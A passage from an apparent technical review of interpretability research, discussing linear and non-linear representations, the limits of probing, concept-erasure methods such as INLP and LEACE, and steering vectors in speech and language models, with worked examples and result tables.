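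In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) claims to have found such a variable. Kim trained an invertible neural network to convert hidden states into new coordinates and reports that changing one coordinate in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B strongly affected whether they refused requests. A linear map trained with the same objective had almost no effect. The non-linear map also worked much better in the middle layers than in the early ones, which Kim takes as evidence that it was not so flexible that it would succeed at any layer.

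These controls are useful, but they don't distinguish a curved feature from a linear subspace with several dimensions, which is the distinction that the circles made important. Changing one coordinate of a linear map always moves the hidden state along the same line, whereas changing one coordinate of a non-linear map can move different inputs in different directions, and these directions may span many dimensions. A linear map with more coordinates would make the comparison fairer.

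The edit was also more than 100 times smaller in total than the edits made by existing linear methods, which had comparable effects but altered many positions. Kim concludes that the non-linear map had located the feature more precisely. But neural networks can be very sensitive to small changes chosen to alter their output, and an optimiser with a flexible map may have found such a change without finding the variable the model normally uses. Sutter and colleagues' success in aligning untrained networks is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Kim's result makes the 2025 statement less secure but is not yet a clear counterexample.

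Kim also cites Gurnee and colleagues (2025) on geometric structures that a model uses for counting. If those structures lie in a small subspace, they would be more examples like those Engels and colleagues found, and Geiger and colleagues' statement would still hold.

There is also evidence that models make non-linear use of information that is easy to read linearly. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden state at the last token of an instruction, such as one asking whether an animal can fly. They ran OLMo-2 models on a query without its instruction and patched in that state, at one layer or at two, from a run that had the instruction. Patching two layers together often improved the answer by more than the sum of the improvements from patching each layer alone.

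Part of this could come from the main measure of improvement, which was one divided by the rank of the correct answer. A single patch that moved the answer from 100th place to 50th would raise the score by 0.01, while patches that together moved it from 100th to second would raise it by 0.49. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits, where this objection doesn't apply. The states for different instructions were also linearly separable. The result is therefore evidence against the assumption that researchers can measure each layer's effect separately and add the effects together, rather than against linear encoding.

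### Curved structure in speech models

Pitch, vowel quality and lexical tone are natural candidates for curved representations, because pitch and vowel quality vary continuously and a tone is often a change in pitch. The studies of these properties discussed above give only indirect evidence about whether their representations are curved. Tanibata and colleagues' results for pitch show no sign of a curve, and Gubian and colleagues compared tones by their mean hidden states, which don't show how the states vary around each mean.

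The edits by Choi and colleagues bear more directly on this view. Some of their changes in sound may have levelled off because a feature's natural states lie on a curve and the edits moved off it in a straight line, but the vocoder could equally be the cause. Voice conversion hints that any curvature is slight, since allowing the map between two speakers to be nonlinear improved the match to the target voice only a little.

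None of these studies tested a curved representation of pitch, vowels or tone causally, by moving hidden states along the proposed curve and measuring the effect on later layers. The clearest curve in a speech model is the circular path that HuBERT's hidden states follow over the course of a word. To test whether later layers use this path, one could shift a frame's hidden state part of the way around the circle and check whether they respond as if the word were further along. A shift of the same length off the circle would be a suitable control.

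## Whether a successful linear probe shows what the model uses

A successful linear probe may have found only a correlate of the feature, and the model's later layers may use neither the feature nor the correlate. Some of the resulting errors occur because the probe is linear, but most would affect any probe.

### Correlated features

If a researcher probes a speech recogniser for accent, and the speakers with one accent mostly used cheap microphones, the probe could score well by detecting microphone noise. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the target feature alone separates the classes perfectly.

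Their proof concerns the widest-margin classifier, which logistic regression tends towards. Suppose there are four hidden states in which the first number stands for accent and the second for noise. The states with the accent are $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and those without it are $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The first number alone separates the classes with a margin of 1. The second number alone doesn't help, since it equals 1 in one state of each class and -1 in the other. But scoring the states along $(1,1)$ widens the margin to about 1.41, so the widest-margin probe gives accent and noise equal weight. This happens because the noise happens to agree with the accent in $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the two states nearest the boundary set by accent alone.

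The same error affects tests of whether a model uses a feature. If the later layers use only the noise, projecting out the probe's direction sends both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$, so those layers lose the information they need for half the inputs. The model's output gets worse, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using the accent. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to amnesic probing, a test that removes what a probe has found and measures how much the model's performance drops.

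A more flexible probe could exploit the same correlate, along with others that a linear probe cannot read. Control tasks would not expose the problem, because they detect memorising. Researchers who know about a correlate, such as phoneme identity, can first remove the part of the hidden states that it predicts, but this doesn't address correlates they haven't thought of.

### Predicting hidden states from features

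High accuracy is also weak evidence of how much of the representation a feature accounts for. In wav2vec 2.0, a linear probe recovers the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) at its best layer, and the phone with 70.3%. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that these numbers don't show that speaker identity is more important. The tasks differ in difficulty, and once a feature's values are far enough apart for a probe to distinguish them, moving them further apart doesn't raise the accuracy. For instance, if the phone changed one number in a noiseless hidden state by $\pm3$ and the speaker changed another by $\pm1$, a probe could recover both perfectly, although the phone would account for 90% of the variance.

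Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the direction. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from a list of features by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure the share of variance the prediction misses,

$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2,$$

then leave out one group of features, refit the regression and record how much $UV$ rises. The rise is what that group contributes beyond all the others. For speech, the groups are 25 acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the probability of each phone, the speaker's label, syntactic features, and fastText word vectors.

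In a regression on about 230,000 audiobook frames, leaving out the acoustic or phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker labels did. This was true of wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition, which further reduced the speaker's contribution. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, phones contributed almost nothing, and without the speaker labels the regression explained almost none of the variance. An ordinary probe could still predict phones from those layers with above-baseline accuracy.

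The method also helps address the concern that a probe for part of speech may only be identifying the word, since many words nearly always belong to one part of speech. Shen and colleagues found that syntactic features improved the prediction even when the word vectors were included, in both BERT and wav2vec 2.0, though less than the word vectors did. They conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what word identity explains.

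That conclusion is probably too strong. The syntactic group includes sentence length and the word's position in the sentence, and BERT receives position as an input, so it could represent position without any grammar. Also, a linear classifier could correctly predict part of speech from the word vectors only 62.8% of the time. A part-of-speech label may therefore help the regression by supplying information about the word that the vectors leave out or encode non-linearly.

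Linearity may distort the result for speakers too. In this regression, a speaker's label can only add the same vector to every frame, but Kamper and colleagues found that a fixed vector captures rather little of how a voice changes WavLM's hidden states. A regression that let the voice affect each phone differently might attribute more to the speaker.

Comparisons between groups also depend on how many numbers represent each group. Reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their contribution to about 57% of its original size, so Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of one feature across models more than comparisons between groups. They also stress that the encoding probe is observational. In the example with $\pm3$ and $\pm1$, the next layer could use only the small difference.

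### An attempt to make speech recognition fairer

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* reports an intervention on speech recognisers, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. If a probe can tell two groups apart, moving the hidden states for the group with more errors towards those for the other group might reduce the recogniser's errors on their speech.

The researchers used three speech-recognition models, each with 24 transformer layers: Whisper-medium and large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The recordings came from the crowd-sourced Common Voice collection and the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same passage. The researchers first fitted linear probes at every layer. The table gives the best scores on Common Voice as macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally.

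| Label | Whisper | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex/gender | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Native/accent | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.544 | 0.190 |
| Age (five groups) | 0.397 | 0.375 | 0.354 | 0.199 |

They then built two kinds of steering vector to move a source group $S$ towards a target group $T$ with a lower word error rate:

$$v_{\text{mean}}=\mu_T-\mu_S,\qquad v_{\text{probe}}=(w_T-w_S)\oslash\sigma.$$

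The first vector is a difference of means. The second consists of the weights of a probe fitted to standardised hidden states, each divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding hidden-state value. The researchers scaled the chosen vector to a set length and added it to every frame at one layer, but only for speakers known to belong to the source group.

After a broad search over layers, strengths and groups, they reran 22 settings, including promising ones and some controls. The word error rate fell in 18, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only nine, and every reduction was less than 0.7 percentage points. For four of these reruns, they also applied a probe at a layer just after the intervention and counted how many source clips it assigned to the target group.

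| Model and change | Vector | Clips | Assigned to target group | Word error rate before | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | Means | 36 | 2.78% → 47.22% | 11.957% | −0.684 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | Means | 263 | 17.87% → 98.48% | 27.618% | −0.440 |
| Whisper, male to female | Probe | 779 | 5.52% → 99.87% | 12.806% | −0.237 |
| wav2vec 2.0, male to female | Probe | 779 | 8.09% → 99.87% | 36.760% | +0.118 |

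The largest improvement closed about 8% of the gap between Spanish and English speakers and is based on 36 clips. It also came with the smallest shift in the probe's classifications, from one clip to 17. In the wav2vec 2.0 setting, the probe assigned 778 of 779 men's clips to the female group, while recognition got slightly worse. The worsening is uncertain, since errors fell in about one in seven bootstrap resamples, but there is no sign of a benefit comparable to the change in the probe's classifications.

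One reason is that the shift had almost disappeared by the final layer of wav2vec 2.0, where the probe assigned 40.56% of the steered clips to the female group, compared with 39.67% without steering. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Whisper the shift was still present at the final layer (96.53%, up from 5.13%) and the gain was still small.

The probe vector itself is another likely reason. Converting a vector from standardised to raw activations requires dividing by $\sigma$ if the vector is used for scoring, but multiplying by $\sigma$ if it is added to the activations. Suppose two numbers distinguish the groups equally well after standardisation, but one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 0.1. After division by $\sigma$, the probe vector points almost entirely along the second number, and a step of length 1 moves that number by about ten standard deviations.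 Such a small step can change the probe's output a lot, and it need not resemble the difference between men's and women's voices. A non-linear probe would not avoid this problem, because small changes along its gradient can also flip its prediction.

The difference of means avoids this problem but has others. For each clip, the researchers averaged the hidden states over time, including the padding added to short recordings. A ten-second clip padded to 30 seconds is two-thirds padding, so the average depends on the clip's length, and differences in speaking rate or sentence length could be mistaken for differences in accent or age. Averaging over time also suits accent poorly, because an accent affects some sounds more than others. Unlike the padding problem, this weakness comes from using a fixed vector, and a change that varied with the sound might work better.

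The search before the reruns makes the successes look more typical than they are. The researchers also did not test random vectors of the same length, so it is unknown whether the small gains depended on the speakers' group. Layers where the probe did well were not reliably good layers for steering. For sex in Whisper, the probe worked best at layer 9 and steering with the difference of means worked best at layer 23. The rank correlation between probe and steering performance across layers was practically zero in that case, though it was 0.64 for age in HuBERT.

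The recognisers may still use the speaker's sex. If a model used it to interpret vowels, making a man's hidden states look female should increase errors rather than reduce them. Checking for a lower word error rate tests whether the intervention helps, which is a narrower question than whether the model uses the feature. The experiment does show that being able to read a label with a probe, and even flip it with a vector, is poor evidence that flipping it will help.

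### Readable features with little effect on the output

In some simpler cases, researchers know exactly what the model needs to compute. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one still open. On the harder versions of the task, probes could predict how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the correct opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position cut it by 1.4.

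Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys that determine attention, and found that the depth and distance directions affected where the model attends. Calling these directions "readable but unused" would therefore be an overstatement, even here. Removing a direction may have little effect because the model can get the same information another way.

Results for larger models are more mixed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with about 6% for features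 that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

The contrast shrank on held-out statements, to 12.2% against 8.5%. Some difference was also likely because Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The ranking by alignment also ignored how active each feature was, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When they took activity into account, removing features chosen for their contribution to the probe flipped 17.6% of answers. The low figure for "probe-only" features therefore reflects the ranking method as much as the probe.

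In speech language models, the geometry of the output explains part of the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five such models to choose which of four emotions a speaker was expressing. The generated answers were right 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the hidden state at the same token was right 75.2% of the time. Part of the difference came from the models' bias towards some answers, which Peng and Nuchged could reduce without labels.

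When a model chooses among four options, only three directions in its final hidden state can affect which option scores highest, and these are given by the differences between the four output vectors. A probe can also read emotion from all the other directions, even though they cannot affect the choice at that point. A non-linear probe might find even more such information. Peng and Nuchged tested an earlier layer with pairs of recordings in which one speaker said the same words with different emotions. Swapping four emotion directions outside the span of the output vectors usually changed the answers little more than swapping random directions did.

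Information that a model does not normally use can still affect its answers if it is amplified. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) added a difference-of-means vector for intonation or emotion to the hidden state at the answer position, and the answers shifted in the predicted direction. However, the vector favoured the chosen class whether or not that class was correct, so the intervention did not make the model use the speaker's actual tone. The later layers can evidently respond to the direction, but the experiment does not measure how much they rely on it without the added vector.

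### How reliable the interventions are

An intervention is good evidence of what a model uses only if it changes the intended feature and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well interventions on BERT meet both conditions, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so an intervention on the subject's number should change the number of "boy" from singular to plural and leave the number of "keys" alone.

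They call the first property completeness, $C$, and the second selectivity, $S$, and define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

To measure them, they fitted a separate validation probe for each of the two nouns, on data they had not used to build the interventions. The two nouns' numbers were independent in this data, so a probe for one would not become more accurate by relying on the other. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting at the last layer.

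| Method | Probe behind it | Effect on the feature | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear | Changes its value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear | Changes its value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear | Changes its value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear | Changes its value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
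| RLACE | Linear | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep pushes the hidden state across the boundaries of several linear probes. The three non-linear methods search for a limited change that makes a multi-layer perceptron predict the other value. At this layer, they damaged the second noun's grammatical number much more than AlterRep did. But they were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable only in layers 10 to 12. Multi-layer perceptrons also predicted the nouns' grammatical number more accurately than linear probes in every layer. Linearity therefore seems to be a limitation in the earlier layers, at least for this feature in this model.

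These scores are limited because they still come from probes. An intervention counts as complete if it has the intended effect on the validation probe's output, and by that standard steering wav2vec 2.0 from male to female would look nearly perfect. Canby and colleagues partly address this problem by checking BERT's choice of verb. Its accuracy was 98.62% before any intervention, and AlterRep brought it close to zero at most strengths, so the change did affect the model's output. But they made this check only at the last layer, where little computation remains. The evidence that non-linear methods do better in earlier layers comes only from the validation probes.

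The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is harder to interpret. After successful removal, the validation probes should give singular and plural equal probability, but a score of 0.33 means that they still gave one of the two about 83% on average. The information may still have been there. But the probes were never trained on hidden states without grammatical number, which no English sentence would produce, so their output could also be a meaningless response to unfamiliar input. Canby and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and doubt that better removal methods would raise the score much.

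## Whether removing a linear subspace removes the information

To check whether they have removed a feature, researchers usually train a new classifier on the altered hidden states. They call it an attacker because people often remove features for privacy or fairness, for instance so that a program that sorts job applications can't use the applicant's gender. The main removal methods are linear and work well against linear attackers, with some qualifications, but much less well against nonlinear ones.

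### Removing one classifier at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, then projects the hidden states onto the classifier's nullspace, the directions that don't affect its output. A new classifier may still be able to predict the feature from other directions, so INLP trains another on the projected states and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common class. Each new classifier's weights are perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection. After 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%.

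INLP can remove everything else along with the feature. In the earlier four-point example, the states with the feature were $(2,1)$ and $(4,1)$ and those without it were $(0,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$. The first classifier uses the second number, and projecting it out leaves the first number, which is still higher on average with the feature. The second round removes that too, so all four states end up at the origin.

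Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection removing the difference of means hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), at least from linear classifiers. The single projection also changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### LEACE and the reason it works

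Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. A linear predictor can do no better than a constant exactly when every class has the same mean. Suppose the classes share the mean $\mu$, and let $\ell$ be any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the one logistic regression minimises. For a linear predictor $b+w\cdot h$ and any class $z$, Jensen's inequality gives

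$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(b+w\cdot h,\;z)\mid z\right]\;\ge\;\ell\left(b+w\cdot\mathbb{E}[h\mid z],\;z\right)=\ell(b+w\cdot\mu,\;z).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b+w\cdot\mu$ for every input, so no linear predictor on the hidden state has a lower loss than the best constant predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant predictor.

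There are many ways to make the means equal, including setting every hidden state to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear map, with an offset, that does so while changing the states least in mean squared distance:

$$r(h)=h-W^{-1}P\,W(h-\mu),\qquad W=\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the states. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by $W$. This is whitening, which gives the states equal variance in every direction.
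2. Use the orthogonal projection $P$ to pick out the part of the whitened state that correlates with the feature.
3. Multiply that part by $W^{-1}$ to undo the whitening, and subtract it from the original state.

For a feature with two values and a difference of means $v$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\,v.$$

LEACE thus measures the feature along the direction that linear regression would choose, $\Sigma^{-1}v$, and subtracts along the difference of means. In the four-point example, it measures along $(0,1)$ and subtracts along $(1,1)$. This sends $(2,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, and $(4,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ to $(3,0)$. The classes now coincide, and the mean squared distance moved is 2. It would be 2.5 for an orthogonal projection along $(1,1)$ that keeps the same overall mean.

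The saving in dimensions is larger in real models. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT. INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The choice of method also affected which layer seemed to use the tags most. Removing them from one layer at a time damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed nearly half of each hidden state, so much of the damage it did could have come from losing other information.

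Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of larger models, fitting each layer's map after altering the layers below. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech. But the loss of Pythia 6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor using only token frequencies would have scored. A model without grammatical categories should still do better than such a predictor, so the removal must have damaged something else too. Random subspaces are a weak control for this damage because a few random directions contain very little of the states' variance.

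### Why the guarantee concerns loss and not accuracy

Suppose the hidden state is a single number. One class has the values $-1$ and 1, and the other has $-2$ and 2. Both classes have mean zero, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the absolute value separates them perfectly. The linear rule "second class if the number is above 1.5" also beats chance, classifying three of the four points correctly.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses but not accuracy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas a convex loss penalises a mistake more the further it lies on the wrong side. The threshold rule puts $-2$ far on the wrong side. As a logistic classifier with a slope of 1, the rule has an average loss of 1.14, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50%". INLP would stop at the same point. Although it defines success in terms of accuracy, the classifiers it trains minimise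 a convex loss, and here they would give the number no weight.

A linear classifier can't perfectly separate two classes with equal means, because if all of one class were on one side of the threshold and all of the other class were on the other side, their means would differ. But its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if 99 members of one class are at 1 and one is at $-99$, and the other class is the mirror image, both means are zero and a threshold at zero classifies 99% of the members correctly.

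Small differences between class means can greatly affect accuracy while barely changing the loss. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that a classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability of just over one half is always right, yet has almost the same loss as guessing. LEACE also makes the means equal only on the data used to fit it. They will differ slightly on new data, so researchers should report accuracy on held-out examples as well as loss.

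### Attackers of a different form

After INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the GloVe vectors to chance, a multi-layer perceptron with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected a result like this because they designed INLP to block only linear classifiers.

One could try to remove the feature non-linearly instead. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, did this with kernels. They trained a projection in the larger space that a kernel defines to hide gender, while a classifier in the same space tried to recover it. A neural network then translated the result back into ordinary word vectors. Before removal, attackers with every kernel had an accuracy above 99%. These are some of the accuracies afterwards:

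| Kernel used for removal | Attacker with the same kernel | Linear attacker | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 65% | 97% |

Removal protected fairly well against the attacker it was trained to defeat, but not at all against the perceptron. Changing only the settings of the polynomial kernel raised the attacker's accuracy from 59% to 98%. Combining several kernels didn't improve protection.

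Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode gender non-linearly. I expect much of the result has a simpler explanation in how the words were labelled. A word counted as male-biased or female-biased according to its score along the direction from "she" to "he".

The property was by definition a linear score, so a linear classifier was bound to predict it well before the removal. After the removal, the perceptron uses anything else in the vector that predicts the score, such as whether the word concerns sport or fashion. Its success shows that correlates of gender survive, which matters for fairness, but it is weaker evidence that gender itself has a curved representation.

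The removal reduced measured bias from 1.56 to about 0.74 on a test of whether male and female first names lie closer to scientific or artistic fields, and the linear kernel did as well as the others. Linear removal may therefore be adequate for weakening such associations, even though a perceptron can undo it.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) instead uses the gradient of a neural classifier to determine a separate direction to remove from each hidden state. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can stop every non-linear attacker without damaging the states, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that in the worst case the states could hold the feature in encrypted form.

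### What later classifiers can recover

A softmax classifier can recover a removed feature even when its scores are linear in the hidden state. Suppose the hidden states form four equal clusters. Those at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ belong to women, and those at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ belong to men, so both groups have mean $(0,0)$. If the classifier is trained with four labels, one per cluster, the label it chooses reveals the gender, because choosing the highest of four scores is a nonlinear operation.

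With two labels, the choice is made by thresholding the difference between two scores. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove that the label then carries no more information than a thresholded linear classifier could already extract from the hidden state. Their proof assumes that such classifiers can extract very little. Equal means alone don't ensure this, as the points at $-2$ and 2 show.

They tested both cases on BERT's hidden states for short biographies, after removing gender with RLACE, a method that trains a linear projection against a linear attacker. For 15 pairs of professions, the predicted profession revealed little about gender. But when they trained a classifier to choose labels that reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it completely. These labels no longer stood for professions, so the experiment measures how much a classifier could leak, not how much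 an ordinary one does. Still, the next layer of a transformer has far more than eight neurons, so linear removal doesn't guarantee that later layers can't use the feature.

### When the feature is bound up with the task

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a result about linear attackers. It studies embeddings (hidden states used as summaries) of images, but its argument applies equally to text and speech. Its medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

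Suppose that after LEACE some linear score is still 1 higher, on average, for a collapsed lung than for a healthy one, both with and without a tube. Collapsed lungs are 77 percentage points more common in the group with tubes, which would raise its average score by 0.77. But LEACE has made the two groups' averages equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77 lower on average than those without. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to help infer whether a patient has a tube. He and colleagues prove the general version, which is that if the task and the feature are associated, and the states keep a linear signal for the task, the feature can't be linearly hidden both overall and within each task class.

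In their experiments, the tube was still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. They also tried a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis but allows the overall means to differ. With this variant, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic performance they had lost under LEACE, and the leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

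The biographies show a similar pattern in text. Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of men and women in the same job. LEACE reduced the gap between genders from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two points. Refitting the classifier to the altered states raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already warned that gender might be hidden in a dataset as a whole but still detectable among nurses, and they adapted INLP to train each classifier within a single profession.

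### Removing phonemes from speech models

A probe that identifies the word "cat" in a speech model may only be reading the sounds [k], [æ] and [t]. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, used linear removal to test this in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They fitted a ridge regression that predicts each frame's hidden state $h_t$ from its phoneme $p_t$, and kept the residual:

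$$r_t=h_t-\hat\mu_{p_t}.$$

The prediction $\hat\mu_{p_t}$ is roughly the mean state for that phoneme, so subtracting it makes the phoneme means nearly equal. LEACE enforces the same condition, but this method requires the researcher to know the phoneme of every frame. Huo and Dunbar repeated the procedure with pairs of neighbouring phonemes and with triphones (a phoneme and the one on either side). They then trained a linear probe to identify the word from a single frame, out of 8,217 candidates.

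Removing phonemes left the overall pattern unchanged. Accuracy still peaked at somewhat above 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing triphones greatly reduced accuracy in most layers. In the four peak layers, it fell substantially for words of three to six phonemes, but stayed well above the 50.3% expected from always choosing the most common word for each triphone. Huo and Dunbar conclude that these layers encode words partly independently of local sounds.

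Even a linear probe could still detect some phoneme information after the removal. In the peak layers, it identified the phoneme in 27–28% of frames, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common one. The main cause seems to be that Huo and Dunbar excluded from the regression any phoneme that was a whole word by itself, such as "a", to avoid removing information about words by mistake. The fitted means therefore differed from the means of all the frames. Including the excluded frames lowered the probe's accuracy to below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

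Subtracting a vector chosen by the label can add information about the label. In the output of HuBERT's convolutional layers, the phoneme probe's accuracy rose from 46% to 78% after the subtraction, and to 100% when Huo and Dunbar did not standardise the states. They suggest this happens because the phonemes' distributions differ in shape. Another possibility is that subtracting a slightly wrong mean from every frame of a phoneme marks those frames in the same way.

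Huo and Dunbar argue that the leftover phoneme information does not explain the word probe's success, because the phoneme probe's accuracy is nearly flat across the middle layers while the word probe's varies a lot. This argument is reasonable for information that a linear probe can read, but they did not try a non-linear phoneme probe. The word probe is itself a softmax classifier with thousands of labels, so it can use phoneme information that a linear phoneme probe cannot read. If it identifies the word as "cat", for example, it has also narrowed the phoneme down to three. The hidden state may also contain the sounds of a longer stretch of speech, which would remain after triphones are removed. Huo and Dunbar accept that the models may gather enough distant context to identify a word without representing the word as such.

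They used five-fold cross-validation on frames but do not say whether they kept all the frames of a recording in the same fold. If they didn't, the probe could have recognised a particular utterance of a word from neighbouring frames it was trained on, which would inflate the accuracy most for rare words.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no word probe. Huo and Dunbar used layer 9 of HuBERT to divide speech into word-like segments and cluster them. With one standard choice of settings, removing phonemes reduced the average difference in pronunciation between segments in the same cluster from 0.508 to 0.463, on a scale where 0 means identical. Removing triphones raised it to 0.556. Linear removal of phonemes can therefore make word-like structure easier to find, but much of that structure depends on short sequences of sounds.

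### Speaker identity after the means are equal

Projecting out a speaker subspace, as Liu and colleagues did, also works by bringing the speakers' means together. Huo and Dunbar object that the researcher has to choose how many directions to remove, and that the directions in which speakers' means vary most may not hold all the information about the speaker. LEACE would resolve the first objection because it removes exactly the directions needed to equalise the means, but a non-linear attacker might still recover speaker information from what remains.

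The voice-conversion experiments by Kamper and colleagues give a reason to expect such an attacker to succeed. With the same vocoder, a constant shift imitated the target voice much less well than an unrestricted linear map did. A constant shift can only match the target speaker's mean, so much of what identifies a voice must lie in how the states vary around their mean, for example in how far apart a speaker's vowels are. Two speakers can have the same mean but differ in this spread, just as the points $-1$ and 1 have the same mean as $-2$ and 2 but are closer together.

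## Whether adding a vector controls a language model

Steering is more demanding than concept erasure, which only has to remove a feature. Steering has to add a feature to the output, keep the rest of the output usable, and do both on inputs that weren't used to build the vector. Changing "king" to "queen" after "Long live the" tests little of this, because the output is a single word. Getting a model to include a chosen topic in a whole answer while keeping the answer usable is harder.

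### Vectors, prompts and fine-tuning on the same test

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) set up such a test for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They steered at two layers of each model and used 500 concepts per layer, each with a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge". For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses served as the contrast. They then tested whether each method could bring the concept into Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions.

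A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to pick the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to score it. They also measured how well many of the methods detect a concept in text, using AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it.

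| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
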